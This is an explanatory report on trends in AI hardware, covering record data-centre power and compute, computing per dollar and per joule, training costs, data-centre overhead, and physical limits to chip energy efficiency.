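According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. The record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The capacity estimate is based on ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation with random errors added to the data, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 a year.

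Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an improvement in energy efficiency by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the older trend. This does not independently confirm that trend, because both figures are partly based on assumptions about efficiency. For most sites, Epoch AI estimates power from evidence such as satellite images, then calculates computing capacity from the efficiency of the chips the company is likely to use.

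Colossus 2, also in Memphis, allows a better comparison because its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has disclosed the types and numbers of its chips. In November 2026 it had the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, according to the Epoch AI figures in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. Its IT power that month was 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws 800 MW on average.

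Colossus 2 uses NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 chips, which, like the H100, are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The site is therefore equivalent to 1.1 million H100s in either format, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The first Colossus had an IT power of about 284 MW, calculated using the method of Pilz and colleagues.

| | Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Ratio | Yearly factor |
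|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 1.1 million | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| IT power | 284 MW | 946 MW | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| IT watts per H100-equivalent | 1,420 | 860 | 0.6 | 0.74 |

Watts per H100-equivalent fell by about 26% a year, so energy efficiency rose by a factor of 1.35 a year. On this evidence, the gap between growth in performance and growth in efficiency has hardly changed since 2025. Performance has grown a little faster than before, and power has also grown faster.

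Owners' announcements are a less reliable guide. According to Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*, Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was already running at 1 GW with about 550,000 chips and would reach 1.5 GW by April. That many chips would provide about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, five times Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 for that month. Musk may have meant the power available to the site rather than the power its chips could use, but that would not explain the difference in computing capacity.

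The next table shows how the ranking of sites changes with the measure. A dash means the site was outside the published top rankings for that measure.

| Site | Owner (main user) | IT power, November 2026 | H100-equivalents, November 2026 | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1.1 million | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
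| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (OpenAI) | 824 MW | – | – |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft (OpenAI, Microsoft) | – | – | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | – | – | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic, has the most power but about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2. It needs about 1,270 watts of IT power for each H100-equivalent, almost 50% more than Colossus 2. The type of chip can evidently affect energy efficiency as much as a year or more of average progress.

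Stargate Abilene ranks third by power but is not among the top five by computing capacity, where fifth place has 584,000 H100-equivalents. That would mean it uses at least 1,410 watts per H100-equivalent, no better than the first Colossus, which is hard to explain because the plans for the site call for newer chips. The power may have become available before all the chips did, or the two rankings may have slightly different dates. Errors could also account for some of the difference, since Epoch AI expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

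The largest AI supercomputer has so far grown faster than the earlier trend. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the largest machine would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, and that the largest in 2030 would need 9 GW of power. Meta's Prometheus site already had an estimated 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, though the site may contain more than one cluster.

Growth may now pause. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to the trend around the start of 2028, when Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Some of that jump could come from the unit of measurement. A Rubin chip counts as nearly nine H100s at 8-bit precision but four at 16-bit, so a site that installs Rubin chips will appear to grow more than twice as much in the 8-bit figures as in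 the 16-bit ones.

Planned power, which doesn't depend on number format, suggests slower growth. Fairwater in Wisconsin, the largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times New Carlisle's present power, reached about 18 months later. At that rate, record power would double every 16 months rather than every ten.

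## How much computing a dollar buys

The cost-efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year between 2019 and 2025, based on estimates of whole-machine costs. Studies of chip prices mostly give a factor between 1.3 and 1.5. Both are slower than in the 1980s and 1990s, when computing per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Owners have had to nearly double their spending each year to raise performance 2.5-fold, whereas at the older rate they would have had to spend only 1.4 times as much each year.

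### Prices from 1940 to the exascale machines

The economist William Nordhaus traced the price of computing over a century and a half, mostly with data from the roboticist Hans Moravec. He found that computing per dollar grew by 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold roughly every five years. The pace varied from under 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s to around 80% after 1980. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares his series with three others and concludes that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter of a century. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive.)

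The series agree partly because two of them share Moravec's data. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different dataset and found that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, but FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years.

In 2017, AI Impacts checked whether the four-year pace still held for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for computer games that now do most AI work. For the cheapest GPUs, 32-bit performance per dollar was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. A separate benchmark gave 12 years. Grace (2017), who led the check, warned that the data were a mess. Large errors hardly matter in a series that spans fourteen factors of ten, but they can hide a few years of progress. She also found that computing was in some cases cheaper than the old trend implied, even though performance per dollar now seemed to be growing more slowly. The old and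 new series may therefore not measure quite the same thing.

Public supercomputers cost far more per operation than the cheapest GPUs. AI Impacts' *Price-performance trend in top supercomputers* (2017) put the cost at about $3 per gigaFLOP/s on Linpack, with China's Sunway TaihuLight the cheapest at $2.94. The best price had halved in four or five years, though the trend rests on nine machines and some doubtful price reports. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or 33 cents per gigaFLOP/s. Cost-efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year between TaihuLight, which dates from 2016, and El Capitan, which took first place in 2024.

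Performance per dollar has grown faster over a longer period. According to figures in The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, a teraFLOP/s from Cray-1A machines would have cost $230 billion in 1977, in 2023 dollars. On El Capitan, it costs about $330. Performance per dollar therefore grew by an average factor of 1.54 a year over 47 years, almost the same as Nordhaus's average.

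The Next Platform expects $200 million to buy much less 64-bit performance from the next supercomputers than it did from El Capitan, because demand from AI companies has raised the price of GPUs. However, its cost figures for those machines are guesses, including $6 billion for one at Argonne National Laboratory.

### GPUs and AI chips since 2006

In a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a factor of 1.33 a year. For 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, though this figure is less certain (95% interval 1.5 to 3.1 years). Epoch AI suspects that the second doubling time is shorter partly because laboratories chose better chips over time.

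*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that NVIDIA released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit performance grew by 62% a year and release prices by 15%, so performance per dollar grew by 41%. For the fastest model of each year, the price rose by 23% a year, and performance per dollar grew two or three percentage points more slowly than across the full range.

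Epoch AI currently finds that performance per dollar, averaged each quarter across all AI chips sold, has grown by 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The figure covers 24 chip models.

The growth was far from steady, according to averages calculated from Epoch AI's data for each chip. Blackwell is the generation of NVIDIA chips after the H100.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar of all chips sold (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
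|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the end of 2025, when most buyers had switched, it was levelling off again.

Price cuts on existing chips contributed little. An H100 bought in late 2025 gave 25% more performance per dollar than one bought in early 2023, a gain of about 8% a year. This was partly because its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and partly because of inflation. Buyers had to switch to a newer chip to do much better.

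The 49% figure also depends somewhat on the method used. Performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold over the eleven quarters from the start of the series to the end, which is only 40% a year. Epoch AI's fitted line is steeper because the gains came in a burst in the second half. The series includes only one change of generation, so it cannot be used to predict how often such bursts will come.

A longer comparison supports the higher figure. In constant dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

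### Why the estimates differ

| What the series covers | Period | Yearly factor | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types of computer | 1940–2001 | 1.55 | 5 |
| Cheapest GPUs, 32-bit | about 2007–2017 | 1.15–1.26 | 10–16 |
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 1.33 | 8 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 1.31 | 8 |
| NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 1.41 | 7 |
| All AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 6 |
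| Whole AI supercomputers, 16-bit | 2019–2025 | 1.3 | 9 |

The estimates differ partly because the studies tracked different chips. AI Impacts tracked the cheapest performance on the market, while most later studies tracked typical chips. When Epoch AI looked only at the GPU with the best value each month, performance per dollar took 9.8 years to grow tenfold, close to the fast end of AI Impacts' range. So the two groups may disagree less about the hardware than it appears from their headline figures.

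The results also depend on how price is defined. Del Sozzo and colleagues use release prices without adjusting for inflation, whereas Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid and adjusts for inflation (without this, its 49% becomes 45%). For chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, Epoch AI counts only what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300. An outside customer would probably get less performance per dollar, because Google would add its own margin.

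The number format has at least as large an effect. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures peak performance at 32 bits, so it misses much of what AI developers gain from lower precision. At the high end, "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, describes a 25-fold gain in performance every five years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that versions of this law compare older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

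Epoch AI tries to avoid the problem by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, so it gets the same score either way. But the method fails for the B300, the GPU in the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at 4,500 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit format and 14,000 in 4-bit, so its 4-bit score is over 50% higher.

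Epoch AI's figures for the GB300 appear to use the 4-bit rating. For developers who train in 8 bits, the 8-bit rating is more relevant. Using it would lower the average for the end of 2025 by about a fifth, and growth since early 2023 would be about 30% a year rather than 40%.

Rental prices don't always move with purchase prices. In 2015, renting computing power cost around a hundred times as much as buying the cheapest equivalent hardware, according to AI Impacts. The rent for one type of machine then fell from $1.17 to $0.62 an hour in two and a half years, much faster than chip prices fell. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud prices for AI training up to 2023 were only about twice the cost of owning the hardware.

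### What the price of a chip covers

Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 costs about $5,300 to make. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold it for about $30,000 in 2023, so manufacturing accounted for less than a fifth of the price. The rest covered design, software and profit. With a margin that large, the price can move independently of production costs.

A factory prints many chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 30 cm across. A defect can ruin a chip, so the cost of each good one depends heavily on the yield, the share that works, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. Large chips are more likely to contain a defect. NVIDIA's chips had grown close to the largest size a factory can print in one piece, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and with Blackwell the company began joining smaller pieces in one package. This improves the yield but requires a very fast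 connection between the pieces.

NVIDIA's data-centre chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data much faster than ordinary graphics memory but costs more. Memory has become cheaper far more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar, the rate at which data reach the chip for each dollar spent, by 8%. At that rate, bandwidth per dollar takes nine years to double, while 16-bit performance per dollar takes two. Chips running trained models often have to wait for data from memory, so a company that runs such models may gain much less from a new chip than its peak performance suggests.

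The price per gigabyte of ordinary computer memory, known as DRAM, also fell much more slowly after 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*. Over the whole period from 1957 to 2020, it fell tenfold about every five years.

The chips themselves accounted for an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of training the models that Cottier and colleagues examined. The rest of the server made up 29%, the network between servers 17% and electricity 9%. If the other costs stay the same, a 10% fall in chip prices therefore reduces the total by only about 4%.

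### Prices during a shortage

Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In a shortage, the price depends on what the most eager buyers will pay, so a cheaper manufacturing process mainly adds to the seller's profit.

The H100 seems to be an example. In early 2025, the newer GB200 offered about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar. An H100 would have had to sell for about $15,000 to match it, but Epoch AI estimates its price that year at $26,000. Buyers still spent $8.7 billion on H100s and the closely related H200s in the first quarter. Many presumably couldn't buy as many of the newer chips as they wanted, though some may have had servers and buildings designed for the H100. The evidence is not strong, because the $26,000 is an estimate and customers paid different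 prices.

Memory has also become scarce, and the organisers of the TOP500 list blamed the shortage for the small number of new machines in 2026. Because every AI chip needs memory, a shortage can limit the supply of finished chips even when factories can make enough processors.

Rents respond to a shortage more directly. Epoch AI assumed a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour for an H100 when it estimated the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI. At $2 an hour and 40% of peak 16-bit performance, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 operations. If a shortage pushed the rent to $3, a dollar would buy a third less computing from the same chip. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, so the rental cost would rise from about $490 million to $740 million.

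### From chip prices to training bills

The compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Chip prices alone would imply a similar factor of 3.4 (5 / 1.49), even though the chip series starts three years later and leaves out servers and networks. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute and cheaper computing for the rest.

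Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI and Stanford University had earlier found that costs grew by a factor of only 2.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out.

Their method charges each model for the value its hardware loses during training. They assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve, which gives approximately

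hourly cost of a chip = value at the start × ln g / 8,760

where g is the yearly growth in performance per dollar and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. They used a g of 1.38. If a chip and its share of the server and network cost $35,000, as at xAI's Colossus, each hour of training costs $1.29. With a g of 1.49 it costs $1.59. Faster progress makes future computing cheaper, but it also makes the hardware a company already owns lose value sooner.

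Much of the difference between 2.4 and 3.5 seems to come from Google's TPUs. Google did not sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises the estimated growth in cost to a factor of 3.0 a year. Training compute was also growing more slowly in their period, by a factor of about 4.2 a year on the estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. Dividing 4.2 by 3.0 gives growth in cost-efficiency of 1.4, and dividing the current compute growth of 5 by 1.4 gives growth in cost of about 3.6. The older and newer figures are therefore compatible, although this calculation combines studies of different models and can't prove that TPUs and faster compute growth explain the whole difference.

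Individual models fall between the two trends. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released 28 months later, cost about $490 million, which implies that training costs grew by a factor of 2.9 a year.

Each of these sums includes only the model's share of the hardware cost. Buying the machines that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the training bill, and a developer without access to such machines has to raise the larger sum. The bill also covers only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues assume that experiments and failed attempts bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run.

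Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-4. Pay for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of it, and cheaper chips don't reduce that pay. Energy was only 2–6%, so even doubling electricity prices would have added little to the total. They still expect developers to have trouble with electricity, because getting enough power to a site can be much harder than paying for it.

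## How much computing a unit of energy buys, and the physical limits

For six decades, computing per joule grew by a factor of about 1.55 a year. After 2000 the rate fell to about 1.3. AI chips have improved by a factor of roughly 1.4 a year, because designers have specialised them for one kind of calculation and for lower-precision numbers. The best available estimate is that present chip technology could still become 200 times more efficient, though that figure could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

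### Koomey's law and its slowdown

*Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) combined Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of the power that computers drew at full load. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. Engineers now call this trend Koomey's law and usually round the doubling time to 18 months. Efficiency was already doubling every 1.35 years in the era of vacuum tubes, before the microchip.

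The performance and energy efficiency of personal computers grew at almost the same rate. From 1975 to 2009, performance doubled every 1.50 years and efficiency every 1.52 years, so a new machine did far more computing than an old one for about the same power.

By 2009 the trend had already weakened. Efficiency at full load has doubled only about every 2.6 years since 2000, according to Electronic Design. That reduced the improvement per decade from 100-fold to about 16-fold. Efficiency in everyday use slowed less, because designers found ways to switch off idle parts of a chip. For servers working at 10% of capacity, it doubled every 1.7 years between 2009 and 2016, compared with 2.9 years at full load. This helps AI clusters little, because their owners try to keep the expensive chips busy all day.

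### Why smaller transistors stopped saving so much energy

A digital chip computes by charging and discharging its transistors and the wires between them. Each cycle turns an energy of about

E = C × V²

into heat, where C is the capacitance (the charge a part holds per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Halving a transistor's dimensions halves its capacitance. If designers also halve the voltage, V² falls to a quarter and each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Engineers call this pattern Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, and it is the source of the eightfold gain that JASON calculated.

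Leakage ended the steady lowering of chip voltages in the mid-2000s. A transistor is a switch that never turns off completely. At room temperature, a 60-millivolt change at its control terminal changes the current by at most a factor of ten. Reducing the transistor's turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts therefore lets about ten times as much current leak through when it is off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) report in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that leakage power was about 0.01% of switching power in chips with features a micrometre wide, but 10% in chips with features a tenth of that size. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all modern processors.) In the early 2000s, forecasters expected leakage to become the main use of power within the decade.

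Designers limited leakage by no longer lowering the voltage and later by adopting the FinFET, a transistor whose control terminal wraps around the channel that carries the current. Figures from Ho and colleagues imply that the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would leak about 520 watts if they were of the older flat type, but leak about 0.01 watts as FinFETs. The voltage has nevertheless stayed near 0.7 volts. One analysis that Ho and colleagues cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, of which 0.2 volts keeps leakage acceptably low and 0.3 volts drives enough current.

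Suppose a new manufacturing process shrinks transistors by 30% in each direction, so that twice as many fit on a chip. If voltage also fell by 30%, as under Dennard scaling, the energy per switch would fall by about 66%. If voltage stayed constant, the energy per switch would fall by only 30%, and the chip would draw 1.4 times the power at the same clock speed. Borkar (2013), an engineer at Intel, predicted roughly this pattern, with transistor density rising by a factor of 1.75 to 2 per generation and voltage staying almost flat. Horowitz (2014) concluded that power, not the number of transistors, had become the main limit on performance, and that further progress would need specialised hardware.

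Wires further limit energy efficiency. Their capacitance per centimetre did not change between 2007 and 2022, according to Ho and colleagues, while the total length of wire on a chip kept growing. Charging wires probably now takes more energy than switching transistors.

### The energy cost of arithmetic and of moving data

Ho and colleagues collected rough energy costs for modern chips. The last column shows the cost for a whole 16-bit number.

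| Step | Picojoules per bit | Picojoules per 16-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | | 0.15 |
| Sending data across a chip | 0.6 | 10 |
| Sending data off the chip | 1–10 | 16–160 |
| Reading data from main memory (DRAM) | 5 | 80 |

Reading a number from memory takes about 500 times as much energy as performing one operation on it. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit rate uses 0.7 picojoules per operation, and the arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of that, even though the chip is built for arithmetic.

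Chips can save energy by using each number many times after fetching it. Google's TPUs do this with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each one passes its numbers on to its neighbour. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers reuses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold. If fetching a number takes 80 picojoules and the chip uses it 256 times, the fetching energy is about 0.3 picojoules per use. NVIDIA's tensor cores also benefit from reusing data.

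These savings depend on the task. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) argues that specialised chips can be very efficient only if the memory is idle most of the time, since memory access sets a floor on the energy per operation. Multiplying large grids of numbers meets that condition, but generating text for a single user doesn't, because the chip has to read each of the model's parameters and then does only about two operations with it. AI companies avoid this problem by answering many users at once, so each read serves all of them.

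Better manufacturing has contributed surprisingly little to energy efficiency. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) compares a 45-nanometre process with a 7-nanometre one, which chip makers introduced about ten years later. Energy per operation fell 2.6-fold on average, according to a summary by the chip-design software company Cadence, or by about 10% a year. Reading notes by kevins981 (2021) on the paper list gains of 2.1- to 3.2-fold for multipliers, 1.3- to 2.4-fold for small on-chip memory and less than twofold for wires. DRAM improved 6.3-fold, mainly because of better packaging.

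Scientific computing has had to rely more on such gains because it needs high-precision numbers. Suarez, Bockelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany*, found that, excluding tensor cores, the 64-bit energy efficiency of GPUs had not improved significantly in ten years. They concluded that the largest gains come from specialisation.

### Gains at a fixed number format

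The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improved by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It listed Meta's MTIA as the most efficient chip at 16-bit precision, with up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, ahead of the H100 with 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate was still roughly 40% a year. Whole AI supercomputers improved a little more slowly, by 34% a year.

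NVIDIA's ratings give some idea of how much of this comes from better chips and how much from shorter number formats. The table divides each chip's dense peak performance by its rated power, leaving out the power used by the rest of the server.

| Chip | Rated power | 16-bit, trillion operations per joule | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 W | 0.4 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 | – |
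| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Rubin (2026) | 1,800 W | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The performance figures for the B200 and Rubin come from NVIDIA, which calls its Rubin figures preliminary. The B200's power figure comes from Andy Sun's comparison of NVIDIA chips, and Rubin's, 1,800 watts, comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps*. Rubin's power is uncertain because a commercial listing, gpuloans' *NVIDIA Rubin R100*, gives 2,300 watts, which would lower all of Rubin's efficiency figures by about a fifth. But 1,800 watts seems more plausible, since NVIDIA's design for a 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips allows only 2,500 watts per chip for everything, including cooling.

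At 16 bits, Rubin is no more efficient than the B200. NVIDIA's 16-bit efficiency has improved about fivefold in the nine years since the V100, or 20% a year. Even between the V100 and the H100, it grew only about 28% a year. At 8 bits, efficiency has improved 3.4-fold since the H100, or about 36% a year. Moving from the H100 at 8 bits to Rubin at 4 bits improved efficiency almost sevenfold, or about 60% a year. Epoch AI's figure of 40% a year is therefore too high for anyone who has to stay with NVIDIA chips and 16 bits, and too low for developers who can keep moving to shorter numbers.

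Using half as many bits for each number halves the energy needed to move it. It also cuts the energy needed to multiply two numbers to about a quarter, because a simple multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Total energy use should therefore fall by a factor of between two and four.

But efficiency growth at a fixed number format also partly reflects NVIDIA's choices about how much of each chip to devote to each format. The B300, an updated B200, has 50% more 4-bit performance, the same 16- and 8-bit performance and a thirtieth of the 64-bit performance. According to Tom's Hardware, it draws 1,400 watts, while the B200 draws up to 1,200. By these ratings, the B300 is 29% more efficient than the B200 at 4 bits and 14% less efficient at 16 bits.

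### The rest of the data centre

Better buildings once saved a lot of energy. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives an industry average PUE, the measure of a site's energy overhead, of 1.5. Google's American sites average 1.08. Moving from an average building to one like Google's gives an owner 1.4 times as much computing per joule. This is a one-time gain, equal to about one year of progress in AI chips. Mytton (2026) points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI companies started in efficient buildings, so their future savings have to come from better chips, better models and fuller use of the equipment. Public centres also have little overhead left to cut. At the eight German supercomputing centres that Suarez and colleagues surveyed, cooling and other infrastructure took 7–15% of the power.

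Epoch AI finds that GPUs take only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that less than half the power goes to the chips and that a significant share of the rest goes to cooling. These figures alone do not show that most of a data centre's electricity is overhead that better engineering could remove.

Epoch AI's calculation does not support that conclusion. It starts with the power of the GPUs and multiplies by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment such as network switches, and by 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, which gives these shares:

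| Part of the data centre | Share of peak power |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 41% |
| Rest of the server | 22% |
| Other computing equipment | 9% |
| Cooling, power conversion and lighting | 29% |

About half of the power that doesn't reach the GPUs therefore goes to the processors, network links and storage that the GPUs depend on for data.

The building's share is also a peak value, because the factor of 1.4 describes a site running at full load. PUE is normally a yearly average. If that average is 1.10, as Pilz and colleagues assume for 2025, the GPUs' share of energy rises to 52%. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50–60% for very large data centres, so the two estimates may differ only because one describes peak power and the other yearly energy. Removing all of the building's overhead would save 9% of the energy used in a year but 29% of the power capacity. Better cooling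 is therefore more valuable to an owner who can't get a larger grid connection than to one who only wants a lower electricity bill.

Given these shares, if NVIDIA halved the energy its GPUs use per operation and nothing else changed, a site's energy per operation would fall by only about a fifth. Servers, networks and cooling have to improve at the same rate as the GPUs for the whole site's efficiency to improve that fast.

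### How much better present chips can become

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the highest energy efficiency that the present type of chip could reach. They ignored leakage, which they expect to stay small, and added up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²)

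They considered 4-bit operations because short numbers need the least energy, and gave each quantity a range.

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

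The lowest estimate for the number of switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, about a tenth of which switch at any one time. The highest estimate includes control circuits and assumes that many more of the transistors switch. The shortest wire length assumes transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, close to the smallest that physics seems to allow. The longest comes from an industry forecast for 2037. The top of the capacitance range matches today's wires, and the bottom assumes that engineers can cut capacitance tenfold.

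At the middle value of each range on a logarithmic scale, switching uses 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from the ranges many times. Their central estimate is lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because in most draws one of the two energies is much larger than the other.

To compare this with the H100's 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, they assumed that an operation on numbers four times as long takes 16 times the energy. That gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. If energy rose only in proportion to the number of bits, as it does for moving data, the limit would be about 830 times the H100's efficiency.

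Rubin can work at 4 bits, so its figure of 19.4 trillion operations per joule needs no conversion and leaves room for a 240-fold improvement. Converting its 16-bit rating in the same way as the H100's leaves room for about a 130-fold improvement. A figure of about 200 therefore still seems reasonable in 2026.

One standard deviation in the simulation is a factor of five, so the remaining improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. The model's inputs are judgements rather than measurements, and most are optimistic. The only wires it includes are the short ones inside the arithmetic circuits, and it leaves out the energy for fetching data from memory. Working chips would probably stop improving well before the limit. But the estimate also excludes some technologies that might go further, including light-based connections, analogue circuits and chips that compute inside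 their memory.

At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years (ln 200 / ln 1.4). The next table gives the time for different limits and rates. The 34% rate is for whole AI supercomputers, and the 20% rate is for NVIDIA's chips at 16 bits.

| Improvement left | Years at 40% a year | Years at 34% | Years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-fold | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 200-fold | 16 | 18 | 29 |
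| 1,000-fold | 21 | 24 | 38 |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at full speed and then stops, but progress would more likely slow gradually. Once efficiency stops improving, a machine can become faster only by drawing proportionally more power.

Such a limit would also cap how much computing a dollar can buy, however cheap chips become, but today's computing is far below that cap. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. At their limit, a dollar of electricity would power about 10^22 16-bit operations, over 10,000 times as many as a dollar now buys in rented H100 time.

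### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

A more basic limit applies to any machine that discards information. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the result, nobody can tell from the 8 which two numbers went in. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

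Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this into a limit on operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it loses at least eight bits, which the note rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly three million times the efficiency of current chips. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chips would reach it in about 44 years. Forethought calls the note rough, and the ten-bit figure is little more than a guess.

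Landauer's limit allows about 25,000 times as many 8-bit operations per unit of energy as the limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for present chips. Part of the difference comes from reliability, because heat would randomly flip a bit stored with only the minimum energy, and protecting it takes 10 to 100 times as much. Real circuits also switch far more than ten transistors per operation and have to charge the wires between them.

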